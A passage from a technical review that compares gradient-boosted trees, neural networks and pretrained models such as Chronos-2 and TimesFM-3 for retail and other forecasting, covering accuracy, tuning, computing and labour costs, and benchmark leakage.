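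Neural networks pretrained on many other tables have since changed the top of the rankings. They take the training rows as input, so they need no tuning on the new data. In *Beyond IID*, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 scored 1,224 and 1,205 at default settings, about level with tuned and ensembled CatBoost. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party copy of the TabArena rankings, showed several untuned pretrained models more than 150 points ahead of every tuned and ensembled tree package on 36 small tables in June 2026.

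The pretrained models fall well behind above about 100,000 training rows, though, and M5's full table is far larger than that. Several of the benchmark's designers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN.

### A forecasting test where the defaults hid useful columns

In *Actor-Enriched Time Series Forecasting of Process Performance* (2025), Leribaux, Oyamada and colleagues used two financial-services logs and one hospital log to forecast how long an organization's cases take from first step to last. Each day they forecast the average duration of the cases starting the next day. The basic models used only past durations, and the enriched models also used data on how employees worked, such as how often they interrupted a task or handed it to a colleague.

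At default settings, the extra columns often gave no advantage. After tuning, they reduced the error of both boosting packages on all three logs. The table shows the RMSE on the latest 20% of each log.

| Log | XGBoost, basic | XGBoost, enriched | LightGBM, basic | LightGBM, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, 2017 (hours) | 10.1 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| Financial, 2012 (hours) | 12.5 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
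| Hospital, 2011 (days) | 22.5 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

The chosen XGBoost settings were far from the defaults, with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3 and 1,000 to 3,000 trees instead of 100. Each tree also used only 90% of the rows and columns. The number of columns may explain why this helped. The employee data consisted of eight daily series. If each had the same lags and rolling statistics as the durations, they would add more than 200 columns to the existing 30 or so, giving the trees many more chances to split on noise.

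This fits the M5 entries, in which the choice of columns seemed to matter more than tuning, but it also means that a forecaster who tests new columns only at default settings may throw away useful ones.

The evidence is weak, though. Leribaux and colleagues did not publish the scores at default settings, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. They also kept the settings under which the enriched models consistently beat the basic ones, instead of tuning each version separately. This favors the extra columns and, as they acknowledge, may have held back the basic models. The uncertainty ranges of the basic and enriched models mostly overlap.

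Tuned XGBoost also beat every recurrent network on both financial logs, with or without the extra columns. On the hospital log, a recurrent network that used only past durations was the most accurate model, with an RMSE of 18.0 days.

### When a default is worth its loss

Even if tuning reliably lowers the error, it is worth doing only if it saves more money than the computing and the analyst's time cost. Suppose forecast errors cost a shop €40,000 a year through waste and lost sales, and that this cost is proportional to the error. Removing 5% of the error then saves €2,000 a year, which may not pay for a week of an analyst's work. For a chain that loses €40 million a year, the same 5% is worth €2 million, so keeping the defaults is reasonable for the shop but not for the chain. The savings may also be smaller than this proportional calculation implies, because of the pack sizes that Kolassa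 pointed out.

Koster and Sigrist did not measure this trade-off or record detailed running times, and they address their advice to people with the resources for moderate tuning. Tuning is also less certain to help in forecasting than on their random splits. It made Löning and Király's forest less accurate on M4, and in VN1 the time spent on tuning showed little connection with rank.

The reply is weaker against improvements that need little computation. Early stopping needs only some held-out data. A forecaster can also copy published tuned defaults, or train three or four models once and keep the one that did best on past data. Someone who rejects a 135-trial search because it takes too much computation can't reject these steps for that reason.

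The case for default settings also depends on the package. In *Beyond IID*, CatBoost gained little from tuning and took the longest of the three boosting packages to tune, so keeping its defaults is easy to justify. LightGBM, the package forecasters usually have in mind when they praise tree defaults, gained the most and was the quickest of the three to tune.

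## Training time and implementation cost

The third claim for tree ensembles is that they take less time and effort to build and run than neural networks. Boosting packages train quickly on ordinary processors, so a forecaster can try many ideas in a day, and users rarely have to write custom code. Januschowski and colleagues use this argument to explain why trees did so well in M5, where time was short. Published measurements support parts of the argument, but the advantage depends on the package, the hardware and, above all, the number of models a forecast needs.

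### The price of neural networks in 2022

In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (2022), Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues timed four neural networks from GluonTS on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 forecasting contest. They trained 50 copies of each network from different random starting weights and took the median forecast.

| Method | Time to train and forecast | Error (sMAPE) |
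|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 34 minutes | 11.17% |
| Median of exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 78 minutes | 10.97% |
| 50 feedforward networks | 23 hours | 11.51% |
| 50 DeepAR networks | 6.3 days | 11.25% |
| All 200 networks | 14.4 days | 10.41% |

The full set of networks had an error 5% lower than that of a combination of the two statistical methods, but took about 265 times as much computing time. That figure excludes the search for good settings, which took another 7,289 hours, or about 300 days on one machine.

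The comparison is often cited as evidence that deep learning requires a lot of computation, but it doesn't show that trees require less, because the table includes no tree ensemble and doesn't name the hardware. Much of the computation also came from training many copies of the networks. A single feedforward network took about 27 minutes, and Makridakis and colleagues found that about 75 of the 200 networks would have given similar accuracy with roughly a third of the computation.

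### Trees and networks on the same machine

*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tests both families on M5 and VN1 data, using a cloud machine with one GPU, six CPU cores and 112 GB of memory. Each method forecast a full year of data, with a new 28-day forecast every day for M5 and a 13-week forecast every week for VN1. The table shows the total minutes each method took for the year, including training, and its error. The error is a scaled squared error similar to the one used in M5, so lower is better.

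| Method | M5, retrained weekly | M5, trained once | M5 error | VN1, retrained weekly | VN1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 174 | 12 | 0.931 | 13 | 6.38 |
| XGBoost | 257 | 19 | 0.738 | 9 | 1.90 |
| LightGBM | 740 | 71 | 0.754 | 130 | 3.54 |
| Random forest | not run | not run | – | 414 | 1.87 |
| Feedforward network | 293 | 177 | 0.804 | 16 | 1.55 |
| NHITS | 366 | 187 | 0.811 | 21 | 1.71 |
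| Convolutional network | 556 | 377 | 0.849 | 19 | 1.96 |

(The errors are for weekly retraining.)

With weekly retraining on M5, LightGBM was the slowest method and CatBoost the fastest, so neither tree ensembles nor neural networks were consistently faster. On VN1, the random forest took about 47 times as long as XGBoost, probably because forests usually grow much deeper trees. Zanotti left the random forest out of the M5 runs because it needed too much computation. The claim that trees train quickly therefore holds for some boosting packages, but not for tree ensembles in general.

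The difference between the two M5 columns gives a rough estimate of the time for one training run, because weekly retraining takes 52 runs instead of one. The 51 extra runs added 6,944 seconds for the feedforward network, or about 136 seconds each. The same calculation gives about 190 seconds for CatBoost, 210 for NHITS, 280 for XGBoost and 790 for LightGBM. With a graphics processor, the two networks trained about as fast as CatBoost, the fastest of the tree models.

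Even when trained only once, the feedforward network needed 177 minutes over the year, probably nearly all of it to produce the daily forecasts. That is about half a minute a day, which hardly matters to a retailer with 28,000 series.

The test machine had only six cores, and LightGBM would probably have done better with more, because tree software spreads its work across processors. Zanotti also assumes a cloud price of $3.50 an hour for every method, although a tree ensemble can run on a cheaper machine with no graphics processor. In 2021 a 32-processor machine cost $0.79 an hour on Google's cloud, according to Wellens and colleagues.

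### What the computing costs in dollars

At $3.50 an hour, a year of weekly retraining on the M5 data costs about $43 for LightGBM, $17 for the feedforward network and $10 for CatBoost. Each costs less than an hour or so of an analyst's time.

The cost differences become important at a much larger scale. Zanotti extrapolates the cost per series to a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, or a billion series, which is about the size of Walmart's problem. If cost grows in proportion to the number of series, the yearly bill would be about $1.53 million for LightGBM, $604,000 for the feedforward network and $358,000 for CatBoost.

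Retraining less often cuts costs for both tree ensembles and neural networks, but by a larger percentage for trees. Moving from weekly to monthly retraining cuts LightGBM's cost by 70%, to $455,000, and the feedforward network's by 31%, to $420,000. LightGBM's M5 error stayed at 0.754, and its quantile loss rose by less than 1%. Training once and forecasting for a year raised the quantile loss of most methods by about 5% or less. Zanotti cautions that demand was stable in both data sets, so a retailer whose market is changing quickly may need to retrain more often.

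### When trees need hundreds of models

Tree ensembles take a lot of computation to train when a forecast needs many of them. In *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, Long, Bui and colleagues (2023) forecast the 10% and 90% quantiles of sales for each of the next 28 days at Tokopedia, an Indonesian online retailer with 246,361 product series in one department alone. The direct approach with LightGBM needs a separate model for each quantile and each day, or 56 models. Splitting the products into four groups by how often and how evenly they sold raised the total to 224.

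This approach was too slow for the whole department, so the test covered 17,926 series and ran on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors and 60 GB of memory. The 224 models took 12.3 days. DeepAR, which needed only one network per group, took 74 minutes on the same series.

Long and colleagues wanted to keep LightGBM without training so many models. Their solution was to forecast groups of near-identical products and then split the forecasts:

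1. Add up the sales of all versions of a product. The retailer calls such a group a catalogue, and "iPhone 11" is an example.
2. Train one LightGBM model on the catalogue series, which are fewer and have fewer zeros. Use it recursively to forecast all 28 days.
3. Multiply each catalogue forecast by the product's share of past sales. If the forecast is 40 phones and green ones made up 15% of past sales, the forecast for green phones is 6.
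4. Turn that number into a range by assuming a probability distribution, such as the negative binomial. The mean is the forecast and the variance comes from the product's own sales history.

In the last step, the two parameters of the negative binomial are

p = mean / variance and r = mean × p / (1 − p)

If the variance of green phone sales is 12, then p is 0.5 and r is 6. The 10% quantile of this distribution is 2 phones and the 90% quantile is 11. Any other quantile can be computed from p and r without extra training.

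The table compares total training times and the quantile loss for each group of products. Smooth products sell on most days in steady amounts, and erratic ones on most days in varying amounts. Intermittent products sell on few days in steady amounts, and lumpy ones on few days in varying amounts.

| Method | Training time | Smooth | Erratic | Lumpy | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, one model per quantile and day | 12.3 days | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.174 |
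| DeepAR | 74 minutes | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.267 | 0.172 |
| LightGBM on catalogues, default settings | 22 minutes | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.215 | 0.180 |
| Linear regression on catalogues | 15 minutes | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.174 |
| Quantiles of past sales | – | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.180 |

The catalogue method took about 1/800 of the direct method's training time, and its loss was 3% to 10% higher. The LightGBM results use the Tweedie loss. DeepAR matched the direct models on smooth and intermittent products but did much worse on the other two groups, so it wasn't a safe replacement despite its speed.

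Linear regression on the catalogues was faster than LightGBM and slightly more accurate in all four groups. All these models used only the last 100 days of sales, with no prices or promotions. Trees are most useful for combining extra information of that kind, so a forecaster who has none may not need them. On intermittent products, even the quantiles of past sales were as accurate as LightGBM on the catalogues.

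The approach also worked on M5, where LightGBM trained in about two minutes on the 3,049 product totals. With the Poisson distribution in the last step, its product-store forecasts would have placed in the top 50 of the 892 teams in the uncertainty track.

### Reusing trees across stores

The M5 winner used 220 models, but many of them learned nearly the same thing, since holidays and price cuts affect stores in similar ways. Wellens and colleagues tested whether a forecaster could train fewer models and adapt them, a technique called transfer learning. They worked with the ten recursive models in the winning entry that each covered one store.

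They first trained one model for each of the three states. They sampled the rows so that each state model had about as much training data as a store model, because settings that suit one amount of data may not suit another. They then copied each state model to the stores in that state and adjusted each copy with a year of that store's sales.

The adjustment kept every split and recalculated only the leaf values. Most of a tree's training time goes into searching for splits, while a leaf value needs only the sums G and H over the leaf's rows. Tests on earlier months showed that replacing the state's leaf values completely worked better than averaging them with the store's.

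Training time fell by 23% to 26% on a server with two 24-core processors and 256 GB of memory, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The adapted models did slightly better on total sales and slightly worse on single products. When Wellens and colleagues used the state models without adjusting them, training time fell by 70%, but accuracy was about 5% worse.

Training three models instead of ten should save 70% of the training time, so the adjustment offset most of that saving. Wellens and colleagues blame LightGBM's function for recalculating leaves, which is slower than it could be and used three times as much memory as ordinary training. They think better software, or a retailer with more stores per state, would increase the saving. They tested the method on only one data set, and stores that differ a lot from their neighbours may need different splits.

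The value of a 25% saving depends on the retailer's size. Wellens and colleagues consider a chain with 1,000 stores and 100,000 products in each that uses an ensemble like the M5 winner's and retrains it every two weeks. They estimate that it would need 5.2 million models a year at a cost of about $686,000, so a 25% cut would save $171,000. Under the same assumptions, training the whole winning M5 entry once would cost about $8. A chain with ten stores could retrain the winner's 220 models every two weeks for around $200 a year, although it would still have to maintain them.

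### Memory

Tree software may need the whole training table in memory, as Januschowski and colleagues note, while a network can read the data in small batches. With 100 daily lags as columns, the M5 table of 59 million rows has 5.9 billion cells, which take up about 47 GB when stored as 8-byte numbers. Long and colleagues found that tables of this size made many algorithms impractical. They split the series into five parts, trained linear models on each part and averaged the forecasts.

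A network doesn't need this table because it can cut a few hundred short windows at a time from the original sales file, which has one number per series and day. Adding series lengthens the file but doesn't change the batch size.

Forecasters can reduce the memory that tree ensembles need in several ways. LightGBM groups the values of each column into at most 255 bins by default, so it can store a cell in one byte. That shrinks the 100-lag table to about 6 GB after preparation. A forecaster can also train on a sample of the series. Long and colleagues tested this with linear regression on Favorita's sales data, and for the smooth and erratic products the error stopped improving at about 5,000 series. They did not run the same test with trees. Memory is therefore a limit for the largest retailers but rarely a reason for a small one to choose a network.

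### Features, code and upkeep

Training times don't include the hours that people spend on a forecasting system. For trees, much of this work is preparing the input columns. Zanotti gave the tree models lags, rolling averages and long-run averages of past sales, along with calendar and product columns. The networks received only the product, calendar and event columns because they compute their own summaries of past sales. However, they have more hyperparameters to set.

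Zanotti avoided much of the work of choosing columns and settings by copying them from top contest entries. The VN1 results suggest how much that work matters. LightGBM's error was more than twice the feedforward network's, and CatBoost's was four times the network's, even though LightGBM was among the top solutions in the actual contest. Zanotti suggests that the lack of established settings for VN1 may be one reason the models did worse there than on M5. A tree model that trains in minutes can still forecast poorly if nobody has found suitable columns and settings for it.

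Quick training lets a forecaster test more changes to a model, because each change requires retraining. Wellens and colleagues report that one of the winner's store models takes 10 to 20 minutes to train on an €11,000 server with no graphics processor. At 10 minutes a run, a forecaster could fit 48 trials into an eight-hour day. DeepAR took about three hours per copy in Makridakis and colleagues' tests, which would allow two or three trials. Tree ensembles lose this advantage over a neural network that trains as quickly as Zanotti's feedforward network.

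The gap between trees and networks in how much custom code they need has also narrowed. In 2020, the third-placed M5 team had to program the Tweedie loss for its network. Zanotti could train all the models with two ready-made libraries from Nixtla, mlforecast for trees and neuralforecast for networks. The user still has to choose a network and work out why it has failed on a particular product.

Both trees and networks also need maintenance after launch. Kolassa points out that among millions of daily forecasts, a few will be badly wrong and someone will complain. The forecaster then has to explain the error and preferably fix it, since a handful of bad forecasts can make staff distrust the whole system and replace its numbers with their own. Retailers also keep introducing new kinds of promotion, and each may need a new column in the data. Januschowski and colleagues consider trees easier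 to diagnose, but Kolassa warns that the standard tools for explaining machine-learning forecasts are hard for non-experts to interpret.

### Amazon's move from forests to networks

Amazon has used both families at a very large scale. In the early 2010s it chose random forests for products with little or no sales history. A forest could learn the whole task in one step, replacing complicated pipelines that first grouped similar products and then forecast a new product as a weighted mix of older ones.

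Amazon's forecasters had to modify the random forest algorithm itself, at a time when XGBoost and LightGBM were not yet available. Some columns applied only to certain products, such as a book's binding or a video game's platform, and product descriptions added many more that were mostly empty. A forest that picks columns at random would often pick useless ones, so the forecasters made it favour informative columns.

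Finding the best split also requires sorting the rows, which became too slow above about 10 million rows. So near the top of each tree, where the groups are largest, the forecasters searched for splits using only a sample of the rows. This made the forests faster and, in most cases, more accurate.

Neural networks later replaced the forests. Januschowski and colleagues write that the networks eventually performed better, but only after intense research. They do not say how much accuracy improved or how many people did the research, so outsiders cannot calculate the return on it. They say that very large operations such as Amazon's benefit from networks designed for the task, and that trees are especially attractive for smaller operations that need a system quickly.

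As with tuning, the cost of research is fixed while its benefit grows with sales. Suppose a firm spends $3 million developing a network that reduces the cost of forecast errors by 3%. A retailer that loses $1 billion a year to such errors would save $30 million and recover the investment in about five weeks, while one that loses $1 million a year would save $30,000 and take 100 years. A smaller firm can now use published networks without repeating Amazon's research, but it still has to adapt them to its own data.

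### A cost sum

For a small firm, labour usually costs more than computing. In this invented example, each method trains once a week, at $2 a run for the trees and $24 for the network, and a day of labour costs $600.

| | Trees | Network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of labour | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Labour | $6,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| Computing for a year | $104 | $1,248 | $1,144 |
| Total for the first year | $6,104 | $16,248 | $10,144 |

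The network's computing costs 12 times as much as the trees', a difference of $1,144 a year, but its labour costs $9,000 more. If the firm does the work once and then pays only for computing, the extra computing takes nearly eight years to cost as much as the extra labour. Zanotti's timings suggest that the computing gap would be even smaller for a retailer with a data set the size of M5.

This result assumes that the network takes longer to build. If a ready-made network took 10 days and the tree features took 25, the network would be $7,856 cheaper in the first year, even with its higher computing cost. The network becomes cheaper once it saves two days of work. The result also depends on the number of series. For Zanotti's billion-series retailer, the difference in yearly computing cost between CatBoost and the feedforward network is about $246,000, far more than the difference in labour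 cost in this example.

A more expensive network can still be worth buying if it forecasts better. A firm that loses $1 million a year to forecast errors would recover the extra $10,144 if the network cut those losses by about 1%. But a 1% gain in accuracy may not produce a 1% saving, as Kolassa's pack-size example shows.

### AI coding agents and the labour term

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code from written instructions, could reduce the largest cost, analysts' hours. The studies of training time don't show by how much, because Zanotti, Long and colleagues, and Wellens and colleagues all measured machine time instead.

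If agents halved the labour for both methods, the trees would take 5 days and the network 12.5. The labour gap would be $4,500, still about four times the computing gap. Agents would have to cut labour by 87% for both methods before the two gaps were equal. Even then the trees would be cheaper, because an equal percentage cut still leaves the network slower to build.

The comparison would change more if coding agents helped more with networks than with trees. Much of the extra work in a network is programming that agents can do, such as adding a loss function or adapting an architecture. If agents cut the labour for the network from 25 days to 10 and left the trees at 10, the only remaining difference would be in computing. But agents can also write the code for lags and rolling averages, which would reduce the labour for trees.

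Agents could raise other costs, because firms pay to use them and can easily run many more experiments with them, which adds to the computing bill of whichever method is slower to train. Some of the work depends on knowledge that may not be in the data, such as how a new promotion works or whether a product was out of stock. A firm can measure the effect of agents by having the same people use them to build a tree model and a network on the same data, and recording the hours, agent fees and error for each.

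## Pretrained models that forecast without training

A pretrained forecasting model removes much of the labour in that comparison, because the user doesn't choose an architecture, a learning rate or an output distribution, and doesn't build lag columns. The developer trains the model once on a large collection of other series. A user then supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without changing the model's weights, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

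### From a history to a forecast

Amazon's Chronos-2, a network with 120 million weights, is one of the best documented of these models. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe the calculation, which starts by rescaling the series:

scaled value = arcsinh((value − mean) / standard deviation)

The arcsinh function is almost a straight line for small numbers and grows like a logarithm for large ones. If a product averages 20 sales a day with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 25 sales is 1 standard deviation above average and becomes 0.88, while a day with 120 is 20 standard deviations above and becomes 3.69. This handles the scaling that users of ordinary networks have to do themselves.

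The software then cuts the series into patches of 16 time steps, so a year of daily sales becomes 23 patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The network updates these lists in layers of two alternating kinds. One kind adds information from other patches of the same series, such as last December's sales for a patch from this December. The other adds information from related series on the same dates. The last layer outputs 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for every future day at once. The software then reverses the scaling, so an output of 0.5 becomes 20 + 5 × sinh(0.5), or 22.6 units.

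Chronos-2 takes a promotion calendar as an additional series of zeros and ones that covers both the past and the days to be forecast. In the earlier eight-day example, a tree found the effect of a promotion by testing splits and stored it in its leaves. Chronos-2 keeps its weights fixed and computes the effect from the supplied history each time it forecasts, which researchers call in-context learning.

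This works because pretraining included many cases, all synthetic, in which one series depends on another. A generator drew random trends and cycles and combined them, sometimes with a delay, so that some series influenced others. The real training data were single series from 23 collections, such as electricity use, taxi trips and web traffic.

A user who does not train the model further has two settings to choose: how much history to supply, up to 8,192 time steps, and whether the model may use other series in the same batch when forecasting each one. Ansari and colleagues recommend testing the second setting on past data, because it can make forecasts worse when the series are unrelated.

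This weakens the claim that neural forecasting needs expert adjustment, at least by the user, though the developers still had to make those adjustments. In their tests, using patches of 64 steps instead of 16 raised the point-forecast error by about 7%. The published weights are an extreme case of carrying over settings, because the expert's choices are built into them.

### TimesFM, Moirai and TabPFN

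Google released TimesFM-3, a model with 330 million weights, on 31 August 2026. Unlike earlier versions, it can use promotions and other variables as well as past values (Jain and Sen, *TimesFM-3*, 2026). In Jain and Sen's example of ice cream sales, the forecast rises by about 20% on each planned promotion day, while a forecast from past sales alone repeats the weekly pattern. According to *Foundation or Formula?*, TimesFM-3 also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending series before forecasting, much as people using tree models do by hand.

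Pretrained forecasting models do not always need to be large. Salesforce's Moirai-2 has only 11 million weights, according to *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026). *Timestral* (2026) presents models in four sizes, from 5 million to 209 million weights, so that users can trade accuracy against computation.

TabPFN takes a different route. It is a network pretrained on synthetic tables, and Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, adapted it to forecasting by turning each series into a table. Each row is a date, and its columns are:

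- the position of the date in the series (0, 1, 2 and so on);
- the year, plus sine and cosine waves for the day of the week, the month and other calendar cycles, which place Sunday next to Monday;
- waves for other cycles that the software detects in the series;
- outside variables known in advance, such as holidays.

The network takes the past rows as examples and predicts a distribution for each future row. It uses no lag columns, so it can forecast the whole horizon at once without recursion. Like a single tree, however, it cannot continue a trend beyond the range of past values.

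*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its general model, which was not trained on time series, beats an earlier TabPFN version specialized for forecasting.

### What happened when the benchmarks included trees

GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark for pretrained models, has 97 tasks and about 144,000 series, but none of its data sets include outside variables. Hoo and colleagues used it to compare TabPFN with statistical methods, ordinary networks and other pretrained models, but not with trees. Jain and Sen compared only pretrained models and ranked TimesFM-3 first on GIFT-Eval and two other benchmarks.

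*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful benchmark for comparing pretrained models with trees. It has 100 tasks, 46 of them with outside variables, and includes data from M5, Rossmann, Favorita, Recruit and the first Walmart contest. The table shows each method's typical error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1. The last column gives the median time to train and forecast, per 100 series and forecast period.

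| Method | Kind | Point error | Quantile error | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.9 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| TabPFN for time series | Pretrained | 0.70 | 0.59 | 109.4 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.4 |
| CatBoost | Trees | 0.76 | 0.77 | 29.5 |
| LightGBM | Trees | 0.78 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
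| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Network trained per task | 0.80 | 0.68 | 828.8 |
| DeepAR | Network trained per task | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1,113.5 |
| Median of four statistical methods | Statistical | 0.84 | 0.79 | 146.9 |

On point forecasts, the pretrained networks beat both tree packages. Chronos-2's error was about 15% below CatBoost's and 18% below LightGBM's. The tree packages beat the ordinary networks, which fits the usual advice to prefer trees.

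The gap was wider for quantile forecasts. Chronos-2's error was 32% below CatBoost's, and even the ordinary networks beat the trees. Part of the reason may be that the trees needed an extra step to produce quantiles, while Chronos-2 was trained on the quantile loss from the start.

### How strong were the trees?

The tree models in fev-bench used close to default settings, with some tuning of the data preparation. A grid search chose how to transform the target and the lags for each task, and simple rules based on the data's frequency chose the lag and date columns. Neither Shchur and colleagues nor Ansari and colleagues mention a search over the learning rate or the number and size of trees.

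Tuning those settings would probably not have closed the gap. On the tabular tasks in *Beyond IID*, tuning reduced the error of boosted trees by far less than Chronos-2's lead here. Better input features might have helped more, as they seem to have done in the M5 competition. Neither team compared a pretrained model with a contest-winning tree entry.

The trees may also have lacked the prices, promotions and weather that Chronos-2 could use, since the descriptions of the tree models cover lags, dates and preprocessing but not outside variables. If so, the comparison on almost half the tasks was unfair. However, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 used no outside variables, and their errors were still about 8% below CatBoost's. The best-supported conclusion is that a good pretrained model beats a nearly default tree model on a broad mix of tasks. It is still unclear whether such a model beats a tree model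 with carefully built retail columns.

Ansari and colleagues also compared Chronos-2 with XGBoost, a standard tool for this work, on daily exchanges of carbon and energy between land and air at 65 sites. They trained XGBoost both on all sites together and on each site separately. Chronos-2 used the recorded weather for the forecast period and had the lowest errors without any training on the data. They don't describe XGBoost's input columns or any tuning, so this evidence is similar to that from fev-bench.

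### A network-traffic study that trees won

Khanal, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *msData*, forecast the download speed of devices on an experimental 5G network for the next 1 to 96 milliseconds. The series had sudden jumps, weak cycles and bursts of noise. The study compared tree-based models, neural networks trained on the data, and pretrained models. Its two main subsets came from a stationary device streaming video and a device on a train browsing the web.

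An adaptive random forest, which keeps updating its trees as new data arrive, performed best. The standard random forest and XGBoost used default values for their own hyperparameters. The best pretrained model was the small version of Chronos-Bolt, a predecessor of Chronos-2. The table shows each model's RMSE, multiplied by 1,000, when the models used only past speeds.

| Method | Stationary, video | Train, web browsing |
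|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 27.0 | 60.5 |
| Chronos-Bolt, after training on this data | 28.1 | 69.4 |
| Chronos-Bolt, zero-shot | 31.3 | 72.4 |
| PatchTST, a network trained on this data | 32.7 | 70.5 |
| Random forest, default | 34.4 | 75.1 |
| XGBoost, default | 35.4 | 77.4 |
| Last value repeated | 41.8 | 72.7 |

Chronos-Bolt beat both default tree ensembles on both subsets without training on the data. The adaptive forest's lead therefore seems to come from continual updating rather than from trees in general. On the train data, the default forest and XGBoost were less accurate than repeating the last value. They had only the last five speeds as inputs, though, while Chronos-Bolt had the whole history.

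Khanal and colleagues also added four measurements of the radio link and its traffic, including the numbers of packets sent and dropped. The adaptive forest's error fell to 17.5 on the first subset and 45.9 on the second. Zero-shot Chronos-Bolt's error fell to 27.3 on the first but rose to 88.6 on the second, higher than that of either default tree ensemble. These results are harder to interpret because Chronos-Bolt received the measurements for the same 96 milliseconds it was forecasting, which a network operator would not have in advance. It also cannot use outside variables directly, so a separate tabular model predicted the speed from them and Chronos-Bolt forecast the remaining error.

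### New England electricity: trees against networks trained from scratch

In *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026) compared ten models on one daily series of electricity demand. They trained the models on 770 days, tuned them on the next 165 with 300 trials per model, and tested them on the following 165. The 118 columns of data included past demand, calendar information, Covid-19 figures and the weather in six cities.

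| Method | RMSE (megawatt-hours) | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 8,316 | 1.9% |
| XGBoost | 9,066 | 2.1% |
| LightGBM | 9,861 | 2.3% |
| Random forest | 11,835 | 2.9% |
| Transformer | 21,294 | 5.4% |
| LSTM | 22,808 | 5.4% |

CatBoost's error was less than half that of either network. Feeding the Transformer's internal summary of the past 30 days into CatBoost raised the RMSE to 9,068. These results are strong evidence for trees over networks trained from scratch on about two years of daily data, but not for trees at default settings, because there were no runs at default settings. The chosen XGBoost model had a learning rate of 0.06 and about 2,600 trees of depth 3, far from the package's defaults.

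Unfortunately, the study didn't include a pretrained model, which would not have had to learn everything from 770 rows. A fair test would give it the same weather and calendar columns as the trees. Removing the Covid-19 columns reduced CatBoost's test error by 1.7%, because the relationships learned during the pandemic no longer held.

### Prices, promotions and new products

Most pretrained models in the 2025 version of fev-bench did not use outside variables, a serious drawback for retailers. Chronos-2 could use any variable that changes over time, and TabPFN could use those known in advance. On the 42 tasks with such variables, using them cut Chronos-2's quantile error by about 10% and TabPFN's by about 13%.

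More variables don't always help, though. In its developers' tests, *t0* (2026), another pretrained model, forecast worse with outside variables than without them on 11 of the 30 fev-bench tasks where the variables' future values are known. The largest increase in error, 15%, was on an electricity series with weather data. Training a tree tests whether a column reduces the error on that data set. A user of a pretrained model can run a similar check by forecasting past periods with and without each variable, which is quick because nothing needs retraining.

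Other limits matter more for retail. Chronos-2 cannot use columns that never change, such as a product's department or a store's type, and its accuracy drops when a series has fewer than about 10 observations. Both limits affect forecasts for new products, for which Amazon once used random forests.

Chronos-2 can share information across the series in a batch, but Ansari and colleagues found that the benefit extends to only about 256 series. A global tree model trained on M5 can learn the effect of a holiday from all 30,490 series. Chronos-2 captures delayed effects best when the delay is about 30 time steps or less.

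A general model can forecast much better with outside variables but still fall short of a specialized one. Ansari and colleagues forecast a year of river flow at 1,582 sites in Germany and scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Chronos-2's median score was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 when it also had rainfall, temperature and solar radiation. A specialized set of recurrent networks scored 0.90, which Chronos-2 matched only after further training on 30 years of data from the same rivers.

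### Did the models train on the test data?

Benchmarks and pretrained models both use public data, so a pretrained model may already have trained on the series it is tested on. Trees trained separately on each task's history cannot gain an advantage this way.

In fev-bench, developers must report which tasks overlap with their model's pretraining data, and the benchmark replaces the model's scores on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, which had no overlap. The overlap was 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai and dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had an overlap, the ranking did not change. According to Google Research's model card, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, TimesFM-3's pretraining excluded data sets that overlap with fev-bench.

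These checks depend on honest and complete reporting, and the rules may still count a model as clean on daily totals when it trained on hourly values of the same series. A subtler problem is that training data can cover the same period as the test data. TimesFM-3 trained on Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, years after the Rossmann contest. Those page views contain no Rossmann sales, but they may reflect holidays and other events that affected sales in the test period.

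A version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data cannot have memorized any real series. Its point-forecast error on fev-bench was about 4% higher than that of the matching version trained on both real and synthetic data, but still about 12% below CatBoost's, so leakage can't explain most of the lead over trees. However, the developers compared designs on the same benchmarks they report, which could make the results look better than they should if those scores guided their choices. Much of the same Amazon team built both Chronos-2 and fev-bench.

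Forecasts submitted before the outcomes exist, as in the HEFTCom energy contest, would settle the matter. Shchur and colleagues regard such tests as a complement to fev-bench, because the results would take months to arrive.

### The cost of millions of forecasts

Ansari and colleagues call Chronos-2 50 times faster than CatBoost, including training and tuning time. In the fev-bench table, Chronos-2 is about 37 times faster than CatBoost but only about 4 times faster than LightGBM. The tree models ran on 16 processor cores and Chronos-2 on a graphics processor. The tree models were also retrained for every forecast period, whereas a shop can train one once and use it for weeks.

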